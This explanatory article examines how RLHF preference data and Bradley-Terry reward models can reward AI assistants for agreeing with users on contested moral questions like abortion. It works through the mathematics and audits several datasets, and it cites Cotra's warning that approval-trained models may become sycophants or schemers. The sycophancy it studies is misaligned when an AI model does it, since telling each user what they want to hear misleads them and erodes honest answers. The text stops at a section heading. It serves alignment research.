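# Human preference data that rewards agreement on contested moral questions

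## How a rater's choice becomes a reward

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that write text by predicting what comes next. Developers shape them partly with preference data, which records which of two or more answers to a prompt a person, called a rater, chose as better. Some raters are paid, and others are ordinary users who click on the answer they like. The method suits many tasks because people can usually recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. It is less reliable on contested moral questions, which are moral and political questions where informed people disagree and there is no agreed answer to check against. A rater who believes abortion is wrong may choose the answer about abortion that supports her view. She may choose it because it is the better answer or because she agrees with it, and the training process treats her choice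 the same way in either case.

### The stages of training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the three training stages that most current language models go through. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example prompts with good responses. In preference alignment, they train it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Some developers add a round of training on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

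The preference stage took its familiar form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers first fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on answers that their labellers had written. They then removed the fine-tuned model's last layer so that it would output a single number instead of text, and trained it on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. The resulting reward model, which some papers call a preference model, gives any answer a score. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the assistant can drift from the fine-tuned version.

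Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs, using the same underlying formula. Best-of-N sampling does not change the assistant, but draws N answers from it and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The rater can also be an AI. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic trained the reward model behind Claude 2 on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. Outsiders do not know the balance of human and AI judgments used for the latest assistants.

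### From a click to a score

Suppose a user writes that abortion is wrong and asks what the assistant thinks. The assistant writes answer A, which agrees with the user on the basis of the fetus's moral standing, and answer B, which disagrees on the basis of a woman's authority over her own body. The rater reads both and picks A.

The training data records only the prompt, the two texts and the rater's choice of A. Anthropic's early rating interface let people grade their preference on an eight-point scale and add notes, but the training of the reward model still reduced the grade to a winner and a loser. The data leaves out the rater's reasons, and also her opinions unless someone asked for them. Nor does her choice mean that A is correct. Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often just the better of the ones on offer,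 so a comparison of two lopsided answers about abortion still produces a winner.

To get from winners to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of the two answers. Then

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The chance that answer A beats answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. A one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

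Fitting the reward model means using the formula to infer scores from raters' choices. The model assigns provisional scores to A and B, and the formula converts the difference into a probability for the choice the rater made. The training penalty, as Lambert writes it, is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the rater chose A, the penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.31 when A's score is one point higher. Training on each record therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

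If a hundred raters see the same pair and sixty pick A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that choices are noisy readings of it. A hundred people who all lean slightly towards A would produce that gap, but so would sixty convinced opponents of abortion and forty convinced supporters of abortion rights, each voting for their own side. The difference hardly matters for two poems about a goldfish, but on abortion the 0.41 may reflect little more than how many people from each side happened to be in the rating pool.

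A reward model also has to score answers to prompts that no rater saw, so it relies on features that recurred among the answers raters preferred. If those answers tended to be longer, length can raise the score, and if they tended to endorse what the user had just said, endorsement can raise it too. In *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture on preference data, Lambert says the single score has to capture helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture. The reward gap is the average score of answers that agree with the user minus the average score of answers to the same prompt that disagree. When the gap is positive, training against the reward model tends to make agreement more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the mechanism mathematically.

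### Agreement with the rater, agreement with the user

So far "her side" has been ambiguous. An answer agrees with the rater if it matches the view of the person rating it, and agrees with the user if it matches the view that the prompt states or implies, whoever does the rating. The reward model receives the prompt and the answer but normally no information about the rater, so a rater's convictions can only affect what it learns through something visible in the text.

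In author-coupled labelling, the user who wrote the prompt also chooses between the answers, so an answer that agrees with the rater also agrees with the view in the prompt. If the user who wrote the abortion prompt likes to see her view confirmed, she chooses answer A, and the reward model can pick up the match between A and the view in her prompt. Users who support abortion rights choose the opposite conclusion when they rate answers to their own prompts, for the same reason. Pooling all these choices cancels out the preferences for either conclusion and leaves a preference for answers that match the view in the prompt.

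A paid rater who supports abortion rights, given the same prompt from a user who opposes them, may pick B, which agrees with her and contradicts the user. If most of the pool shares her view and votes on it, the answer in favour of abortion rights wins whether the user supports or opposes them. The reward model can then learn a slant, which is a lean toward one side of a disputed question regardless of who asks.

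In a third case, a rater who supports abortion rights may still pick A because she thinks an assistant should be courteous to the user, or because she reads her instructions that way. Lambert considers it an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. Her choice rewards agreement with the user even though she disagrees with the answer. Having someone other than the user rate the answers therefore removes one reason that agreement gets rewarded, but not this one.

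Some researchers still recommend separating the person who writes a prompt from the person who labels the answers. When Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare answers to a user's mistaken claim, they made sure the workers were not the users who believed the claim, and expected this to make the judgments more reliable. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring the question of whether a prompt's author should label the answers at all. The separation is less practical in a long conversation, because somebody has to choose an answer before the next turn can begin.

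A finished assistant can also have both a political slant and a tendency to agree with the user, and a good measurement has to separate the two. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) did this using 450 dilemmas about American policy. They first gave each of thirteen models a neutral news item and had three language models score the model's commentary from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). Two of the three judges were also among the thirteen, so they helped to score their own commentary. The researchers then repeated the item with either a user's opinion or only a label for the user's political type added, and recorded how far the score moved. The first score measures slant, and the change measures agreement with the user. A model that scores −3 on the neutral item and −1 for a conservative user leans left but also shifts toward the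 user.

Sycophancy is a model's unwarranted agreement with or approval of the user, so neither of these is sycophancy yet. Researchers define the term differently. Sharma and colleagues use it for seeking human approval in unwanted ways. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false belief, whether the user states it or implies it in framing a question, though they acknowledge that others also use the term for uncritical moral endorsement. By their definition, nobody can call Answer A sycophantic without first deciding that the user is wrong about abortion. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) has a category meant for politics, "perspective sycophancy", which covers excessive mirroring of a user's viewpoint, but applying it requires deciding how much mirroring is excessive. For contested questions, it is safer to measure agreement first and argue separately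 about whether it was warranted.

### Belief bias and the missing answer key

Belief bias may partly explain why a rater would favour her own side without meaning to. It is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion, not by whether the conclusion follows. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a short argument: all flowers have petals, all roses have petals, therefore all roses are flowers. Many people accept this as valid because the conclusion is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. An argument of the same form can reach a false conclusion from true premises: all cats are animals, all dogs are animals, therefore all dogs are cats.

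Trippas and colleagues distinguish belief bias from motivated reasoning, in which people defend beliefs they care about. Belief bias can occur even when people have little at stake, as with whether roses are flowers. A rater comparing two answers about abortion may be subject to both effects. She finds A's argument tighter than B's and sincerely reports A as the better answer.

When a rater misjudges a factual question, other people can catch the mistake. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave Google's Flan-PaLM models false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected the sums nearly every time, but they tended to accept them when the prompt came from a user who claimed to agree with them. Anyone could show that a rater who approved such an answer was wrong. Developers can also slip questions with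 known answers into the rating queue, discard careless raters, or replace the rater with a program. According to Shapira and colleagues, a reward that favours wrong answers indicates a fault in the checker if a program checks correctness, whereas a bias in a reward based on people's preferences statistically reflects those people.

No such check exists for the abortion pair, and the rater who picks A may not have made a mistake. She may have thought about the question for years. If she has good grounds for her conclusion, she also has grounds to suspect that B's argument fails somewhere, much as a chemist would distrust a proof that water contains no oxygen. Trippas and colleagues note that relying on prior belief is thought to be desirable in many circumstances. A supporter of abortion rights can reason the same way about A. The user's purpose also matters, since someone preparing a talk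 for an anti-abortion group may get more from A than from a rebuttal.

Moral ratings can still be criticised. If Answer A misstates the law or a fact about fetal development, a rater who overlooks the mistake because she likes the conclusion has made an ordinary error. She can also misjudge whether an argument is valid, or whether an answer describes the other side in terms that side would accept. No answer key covers her remaining preference for one conclusion over the other, but a pattern of choices can show more about it than a single choice. If she rewards a one-sided answer that favours her view and marks down an equally one-sided answer that favours the opposite view, a taste for directness alone does not explain her ratings.

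### Early history

The worry that training on human approval can produce a model that pursues approval itself is older than most of the data. Ajeya Cotra raised it in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, arguing that human evaluators are fallible and will sometimes approve of bad behaviour because it looks good on the surface. The post compares training a powerful model to being an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are saints who want to help, some are schemers with plans of their own, and some are sycophants who do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. A child's interview will not screen out the sycophants. Cotra's examples were a financial adviser model that steers clients into Ponzi schemes and a journalist model that invents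 stories for readership. In these cases the evaluator is simply mistaken. The post is not about moral disagreement, and it includes no measurements of evaluators.

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic turned the idea into a test that used disputed opinions. A user gives a short biography that reveals his views, then asks a multiple-choice question. The score is the share of the model's answers that match the user's view. According to *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), the questions come from the PhilPapers 2020 Survey in philosophy, a survey of opinions in natural language processing, and the Pew Research Center's political typology quiz. Yang and colleagues note that 50% is the neutral score when a question has two options. Some of the philosophy questions have more options, so the score expected by chance is lower for them.

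The design keeps a model's own slant out of the score fairly well. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* drew 300 political items from the test, 159 with liberal users and 141 with conservative ones, so a model that always gave the liberal answer would match the user in only about 53% of them. Wei and colleagues also tested their own models with the user's opinions deleted and found no inherent preference for the answers that would have matched those opinions.

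According to Wei and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found that larger models, up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), agreed with the user more, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback did not reduce this agreement and sometimes increased it. The second finding fitted the suspicion that raters reward agreement, but the test measures how models behave and involves no raters. A year later, Sharma and colleagues still said it was unclear whether flaws in human preferences drove such behaviour. Yang and colleagues have since found, in three small open models, that most of the agreement on this test was present before preference training began.

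## The mathematics of a small bias in ratings

A slight bias in the ratings can become a strong tendency in the trained assistant. Shapira and colleagues explain how in two steps. They first take the reward as given and ask how optimising it changes the assistant's answers, then ask how the raters' choices produced that reward. Their analysis assumes an idealised setting with unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to assign any scores, and an optimiser that reaches the exact optimum.

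### Reweighting the base model's answers

Take the assistant as it stands before reinforcement learning, and call it the base model. Given a prompt, it produces each possible answer y with some probability π_base(y). Reinforcement learning looks for new probabilities that maximise

average reward − (1/β) × distance from the base model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The number β is the optimisation strength. When β is small, moving away from the base model costs a lot and the assistant stays close to it. When β is large, reward dominates. The problem has an exact solution:

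π_β(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the answer's reward, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under this formula, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, so an answer that the base model never gives still has probability zero after training.

Now let A(y) equal 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. The average of A is the rate of agreement, and a line of algebra gives the change in that rate:

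agreement after − agreement before = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

The covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together, is calculated over the base model's own answers. Since Z is always positive, agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to carry more weight than disagreeing ones. The formula is exact at any strength and applies to any bounded property of an answer, such as length, flattery or the use of bullet points.

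Under weak optimisation the exponential is close to a straight line, exp(βr) ≈ 1 + βr, and the result simplifies. If p is the base model's rate of agreement, then

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

The sign of the reward gap alone now determines the direction of drift. The middle factor, p(1 − p), is 0.25 when the base model agrees half the time and under 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time. A model that nearly always gives the same answer, whatever the user believes, therefore hardly changes at first.

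Strong optimisation is less predictable because the exponential gives the highest scores so much weight. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the direction reverses. For example, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 disagreeing answers score 0 and the other one, which is superbly reasoned, scores 3. The reward gap is 0.97 in favour of agreement. Starting from an even split, agreement rises to 70% at strength 1 but drops to 20% at strength 3, because each superb answer then has about 400 times the weight of an agreeing one.

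Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, but with ranks instead of rewards. If U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, that answer's weight is N × U^(N−1). Agreement rises if and only if it covaries positively with that weight. This rule is exact for best-of-N when there are no ties, while practical reinforcement learning only approximates the exponential formula.

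### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Optimisation can enlarge a bias in the reward but cannot create one, so the bias has to come from the ratings. It can come only from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that does not. Comparing two answers that both oppose abortion trains the reward model to score the better-written one higher, but it does not move one side's scores relative to the other's.

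If the agreeing answer wins a mixed pair with probability P, its log-odds are ln(P / (1 − P)). They are zero if both answers are equally likely to win, positive if the agreeing answer usually wins, and negative if it usually loses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two answers' scores. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds over all mixed pairs and show that the reward gap has the same sign as this average. Their proof implies the stronger result that the two are equal if some set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices.

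The share of comparisons that agreeing answers win is simpler than the average log-odds but can't replace it, because a few answers that almost always lose can make the average negative even when most answers usually win. Suppose four in five of the answers that agree with an opponent of abortion are civil, and each beats a disagreeing answer 70% of the time, for log-odds of 0.85. The remaining fifth call women who have abortions murderers and lose 99% of the time, for log-odds of −4.60. Agreeing answers win 56% of comparisons overall, but the reward gap is 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 4.60 = −0.24, so the average agreeing answer scores lower than the average disagreeing one.

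A negative gap of this sort does little to stop training from increasing agreement. At strength 0.1, agreement falls from 50% to 49.9%. At strength 1, it rises to 65%, because training has almost eliminated the abusive answers and left the civil ones, which raters favour. An auditor trying to predict the effect of training therefore needs the spread of scores on each side as well as the gap.

Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers, three of which form a circle: b usually beats d, d usually beats c, and c usually beats b. The best-fitting scores produce a gap of −0.07 even though the average log-odds is +0.32. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), circles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. A pool of raters with conflicting views can also produce them, even if each rater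 is consistent.

Shapira and colleagues also prove a bound on the effect of prediction errors. If the true and predicted win rates for mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, an average log-odds of 0.405 guarantees a positive gap as long as the predictions are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average. That is a fairly tight requirement for a reward model that must summarise a divided population with one score per answer.

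### A 60% preference at three strengths

Suppose that whenever an agreeing answer is compared with a disagreeing one, it has a 60% chance of winning. The reward gap between them is then ln 1.5, or 0.405. Training at strength β multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by exp(0.405β), which is 1.5 to the power β.

| Agreement before training | Strength 1 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
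| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

When the base model starts evenly split and the strength is 1, the assistant agrees with users exactly as often as raters favoured agreement. At higher strengths it exaggerates the raters' preference, until a 60–40 split in their choices becomes a 98–2 split in the assistant's answers. The bottom row shows that a base model with a firm initial tendency needs a higher strength to shift, but it does eventually shift.

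The assumption of equal scores within each group is mostly a convenience. The figures stay the same if the scores vary, as long as they vary in the same way in both groups and the agreeing answers' scores are shifted up by 0.405. The assumption matters more for best-of-N sampling. With equal scores, an agreeing answer always beats a disagreeing one, however small its lead, so the assistant disagrees only if all N draws disagree. Agreement reaches 75% with two draws and 94% with four. If the scores in each group instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the two groups overlap heavily and two draws yield only 56% agreement.

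Collecting more ratings would not shrink the bias. A million ratings would only estimate the 60% more precisely than a thousand would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain why in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a proposal about raters who work under stress. Fluctuations around a stable preference average out as a dataset grows, but a persistent shift in one direction does not, even when raters work independently. The paper offers a hypothesis and an audit plan without measurements, but this statistical point applies to any consistent bias.

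Nobody can determine the strength from a released assistant, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, and a real training run may stop well short of the optimum. The theory also doesn't predict that training will increase agreement, since the gap can be negative. In the open models that Yang and colleagues examined, the preference stage raised sycophancy scores in four of nine comparisons and lowered them or left them unchanged in the other five.

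### One bias, two faults

When raters favour their own views, the outcome depends on who rates which prompts. An example shows by how much.

Suppose 70% of raters hold view L on a moral question and 30% hold view R. Each rater chooses between one answer that argues for L and one that argues for R, and picks the answer that matches her own view 80% of the time.

With independent raters, the L answer wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of comparisons regardless of who asks, which produces a slant toward L.

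When labelling is author-coupled and prompts reveal the users' views, the answer that matches the user's view wins 80% of the time on both sides, so the reward model learns to reward agreement with every user. The table shows the results when the base model starts from an even split, again with equal scores within each group.

| Who rates | User's view | Agreeing answer wins | Reward gap | Agreement at strength 1 | Agreement at strength 5 |
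|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent raters | L | 62% | +0.49 | 62% | 92% |
| Independent raters | R | 38% | −0.49 | 38% | 8% |
| The prompt's author | L | 80% | +1.39 | 80% | 99.9% |
| The prompt's author | R | 80% | +1.39 | 80% | 99.9% |

The raters and their bias stay the same throughout. Separating authors from raters replaces the agreement with a slant toward the majority of the rating pool, which a developer may or may not consider an improvement.

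The separation also makes no difference when prompts don't reveal the user's view. If people ask only whether abortion is wrong, and 70% of those who ask and rate hold L, then the L answer wins 62% of the time under author-coupled labelling too. A model trained on a single dataset can therefore learn to favour L when the question is neutral and to agree with the user when the question reveals their view.

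Real datasets may mix the two kinds of labelling. If authors supply half the ratings and independent raters the other half, the agreeing answer wins 71% of the time for users who hold L and 59% for users who hold R, so the assistant learns to agree with both groups, but more readily with L. In this example, the assistant starts to agree with users who hold R, the minority view, once authors supply more than about 29% of the ratings.

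An average over all users can mislead anyone who audits preference data. Suppose independent raters make all the comparisons and 70% of users hold L. The answer that agrees with the user then wins 0.7 × 0.62 + 0.3 × 0.38 = 55% of comparisons. An auditor who looked only at this average would report a preference for agreement with users, although no rater took the user's view into account. Splitting the figures by the user's view would reveal the mistake, because the agreeing answer wins 62% of comparisons for users who hold L and only 38% for the others.

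### The author-coupling conjecture

Raters may reward agreement with the user out of courtesy or because they share the user's view. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared views matter much, training on author-coupled ratings will produce more sycophantic reward models and assistants than training on independent ratings.

If courtesy causes most of the bias, separating authors from raters will change little, so testing the conjecture would also show which motive is stronger.

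No direct test of this seems to have been published. The closest evidence is in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), in which Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues used a language model to grade how far answers in three public datasets validated the user's claims. On contested moral and interpersonal claims, the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 19.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, 14.7 in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 3.3 in Community Alignment.

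Author-coupling does not seem to be the main cause of the differences in margin, although it fits the order of the datasets on moral claims. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users, HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests themselves, and Community Alignment includes prompts that its designers wrote. But across all claims, HH-RLHF had a larger margin than Chatbot Arena, 10.6 points against 8.6. Community Alignment also contains a great deal of author-coupled labelling. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reports that annotators rated answers both to pre-set prompts and to their own, and always supplied the prompt after the first turn. Conversations ran for two to four turns, so annotators wrote at least half the prompts. If author-coupling were the main cause, Community Alignment's margin ought to be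 larger than 3.3 points.

The datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive. Community Alignment's annotators came from five countries and chose among four answers, most of them written by a model to differ from one another, while Chatbot Arena's voters usually compared answers from two different models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not split their results by who wrote the prompt. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) offers a weak hint against the conjecture. Participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality both in a hypothetical chat and in a live one, so taking part in the conversation did not obviously strengthen the preference.

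The Community Alignment dataset could support a better test. At least ten annotators rated answers to each of 2,582 pre-set prompts, and the same people rated answers to prompts they wrote themselves. Comparing the two sets of ratings would hold recruitment and instructions fixed, though people's own prompts probably reveal more of their opinions than pre-set ones do. The cleanest design would have a prompt's author and several strangers rate the same pair of answers, and would record each rater's views.

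### Questions with no settled answer

Shapira and colleagues use the word sycophancy only for agreement with false beliefs, but their theorems do not depend on that restriction. The variable A records only whether an answer endorses the user's stance, and they note that it does not account for factual accuracy or morality. The covariance between agreement and weight therefore still determines the direction of drift on an abortion prompt.

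The drift may be easier to produce on contested moral questions. A base model trained on a lot of writing from both sides of the abortion debate can plausibly produce either conclusion, so p(1 − p) is close to its maximum. For a sum the model can do reliably, p(1 − p) is tiny because the model gives nearly the same answer whatever the user believes.

The judgment that the drift is an error does not carry over to contested moral questions. If agreement with opponents of abortion rises from 50% to 88%, we cannot tell from the mathematics whether the assistant has become worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues account for this in their grading by counting agreement as inappropriate only when a claim warrants correction, and by labeling contested and value-based claims separately from false ones.

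Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty that stops agreement from rising above the base model's rate. With false beliefs, less agreement is better, so the base rate is at least a sensible ceiling. But on a contested question such as abortion, the base rate reflects the earlier training data, and there is no particular reason to think it is right.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the average log-odds can favour agreement on prompts from opposite sides of the same issue. An assistant trained on such ratings may tell one user that abortion is wrong and another that it is permissible. These assertions conflict, and the assistant's choice between them depends on the user's opinion. A developer can object to that without taking a position on abortion. The objection does not apply if both users asked for help arguing their case, or if the assistant consistently gives every user the same conclusion.

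### Pooling raters who disagree

In the example with independent raters, one score had to represent two camps. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rating but is not an input to the reward model. A rater's moral views, mood and reading of the instructions are all hidden context.

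Their main theorem is that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to such ratings ranks the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average probability of beating the other answers. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their place on each voter's list.

Borda count can contradict a majority. Suppose raters rank a defence of abortion rights, an answer that sets out both sides, and a crude attack on abortion. Supporters of abortion rights make up 60% of the pool and rank the answers in that order. The other 40% oppose abortion but dislike the crude answer, so they put the balanced answer first, the crude attack second and the defence last. The defence beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. The balanced answer beats the defence 40% of the time and the crude attack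 every time, so its Borda count is 0.7. The fitted scores place the balanced answer about 0.31 above the defence, although 60% of raters prefer the defence.

Without the crude attack in the comparison, the defence of abortion rights ranks first. The ranking of two answers therefore depends on which other answers the raters saw, and the developer's sampling method determines that. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a related problem. Candidate answers drawn from one model in the usual way were so alike that four different training methods failed to steer models toward a chosen set of values. Prompting the model for varied candidates raised the fine-tuned models' win rate against the original from near chance to roughly 70–90%. A language model judged these comparisons, so the results concern the candidates rather than human raters.

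Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the example, supporters of abortion rights can make their favourite, the defence, win by pretending to prefer the crude attack to the balanced answer. The balanced answer's count then falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and the defence wins with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this incentive as a general weakness of training on pooled preferences. A paid annotator may never think of lying this way, but an organised group that rates answers in public could use the tactic.

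Pairwise choices also leave out how much raters care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains a little from this, while the poorer students lose a lot. Mentioning the grant would give a higher average benefit, but Borda count plays down extreme gains and losses. This also has an advantage on moral questions, since giving more weight to the most intense preferences would give zealots more influence, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

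Siththaranjan and colleagues identify conditions under which pooling is harmless. If hidden context spreads raters' opinions in the same way for every answer, the fitted scores rank answers by their average value to raters. That may be roughly true of recipes, but it is unlikely to be true of abortion, where an answer that takes a side divides raters far more than an answer that explains the law. They also prove that, in general, no method that uses only pairwise choices can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data.

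Pairwise choices also cannot reveal the camps, because a divided pool and one with a mild shared preference can produce the same win rate. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that rankings of three or more answers are necessary to identify the hidden types of rater. The abortion example suggests why longer rankings help. Two opposed camps produce two characteristic orderings, while a single population of uncertain raters would produce every possible ordering.

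Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of scores. Their method, distributional preference learning, estimates a mean and a spread, or a full distribution, so an answer that divides raters gets a wide range. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers themselves accounted for 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings and 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings, but only 0.53 when they pooled the two. The method therefore detected the conflict without any information about it.

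They then scored each answer by the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The best version of the cautious scoring cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. On abortion, the same method would favour answers that no camp strongly dislikes. But the hidden conflict in this experiment was between two sets of instructions, and the researchers did not test raters with opposed moral views.

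*MiCRo* (2025) replaces the single reward with a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one for each subpopulation, whose weights depend on the prompt. This avoids forcing L and R raters into one score. But if a prompt reveals that the user holds R and the weights shift toward the R raters, the user receives the answer that people who share her view prefer. This is ordinary personalisation when the choice is about writing style, but on a contested moral question it can lead the model to agree with every user again, even when none of the raters wrote the prompts.

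## What existing preference datasets reward

The mathematics assumes that raters prefer agreement. Some records of their choices are public, so researchers can check whether they do and how strongly. Researchers take pairs of answers that people have already compared, have a language model judge how much each answer agrees with the user, and check which one people chose. In most of these audits, the answer that agrees more with the user wins somewhat more often than it loses.

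### A regression on HH-RLHF

Sharma and colleagues carried out the first of these audits in 2023, using 15,000 pairs drawn at random from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of crowdworkers' comparisons. They used Claude 2 to generate properties of an answer that might sway a rater, then merged the overlapping ones into 23 features, such as how truthful, well written, empathetic or assertive an answer is. They then used GPT-4 to compare the two answers in each pair on every feature. A feature counts as +1 if answer A has more of it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal.

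The statistical model is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference between the two scores written as a weighted sum:

r_A − r_B = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is one of GPT-4's verdicts, and each α is a weight estimated from the raters' choices. A positive weight means that the feature helps an answer win when the two answers are otherwise equal. The method is Bayesian and uses a prior that pulls every weight towards zero, so it tends to understate effects a little.

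The model predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of the pairs held back from the fitting. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%. The 23 features therefore capture nearly as much about these raters' preferences as the larger model learned from the full text.

Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, and it stayed among the top features when the researchers varied the analysis. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. At the top of that range, an answer with the feature wins 56% of otherwise even comparisons. Under the reweighting formula at strength 5, even that small lead would raise an assistant's rate of agreement from 50% to 77%, if the answers differed in nothing else that raters cared about.

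The main difficulty is that "matching the user's beliefs" can include following a request as well as agreeing with an opinion. Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-4 which answer better matched the preferences, biases and beliefs the human stated, and separately which better matched those the human implied. They report the two together because the separate estimates were unreliable. If a user asks for a vegetarian recipe and one answer contains chicken, the other answer matches her preferences better, and a rater who picks it is only rewarding the assistant for following her request. The published effect doesn't separate such cases from an answer that endorses her opinion of abortion. The researchers also didn't sort the pairs by topic.

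A second difficulty is that the weight on matching beliefs could understate the full advantage of agreeing with the user. An answer that agrees often sounds warmer too, and the regression counts the appeal of that warmth under empathy.

### Sympathy in personal advice

People who ask for personal advice seldom state an opinion, but they often hope the answer will make them look reasonable. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Social Sycophancy* using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. They used GPT-4o to select 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets: 946 from PRISM, 359 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 99 from UltraFeedback. A language model then marked whether the preferred and rejected answers to each request protected the user's face in various ways. UltraFeedback's ratings come from an AI, so about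 7% of the sample does not record human choices.

Preferred answers offered slightly more emotional validation and used slightly more indirect language than rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the later, published version of the work, reports validation in 38% of preferred answers and 33% of rejected ones, and indirect language in 58% of preferred answers and 54% of rejected ones.

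Validation and indirect language don't amount to agreement on a moral question. An assistant can say "I'm sorry to hear this" (validation) and "you might want to try" (indirect language) to a woman considering an abortion and then give either opinion. Accepting the user's framing is closer to agreement, because it means answering within the user's assumptions. In one example, a longboarder who has nearly been hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. An answer that offers tips accepts the framing, while one that calls the fear sensible challenges it.

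The 2026 version also includes 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, half from the helpfulness part and half from the harmlessness part. Here too, preferred and rejected answers accepted the user's framing equally often overall, about 55% of the time. But the two parts showed opposite effects. Where crowdworkers judged helpfulness, 79% of preferred answers accepted the framing, compared with 60% of rejected ones. Where they judged harmlessness, 31% of preferred answers accepted it, compared with 49% of rejected ones, probably because many of the preferred answers were refusals. The helpfulness result fits what Sharma and colleagues found in the same part of the data. The contrast between the two parts also means that the instructions given to raters can reverse the preference within one dataset.

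### Sorting agreement by the claim

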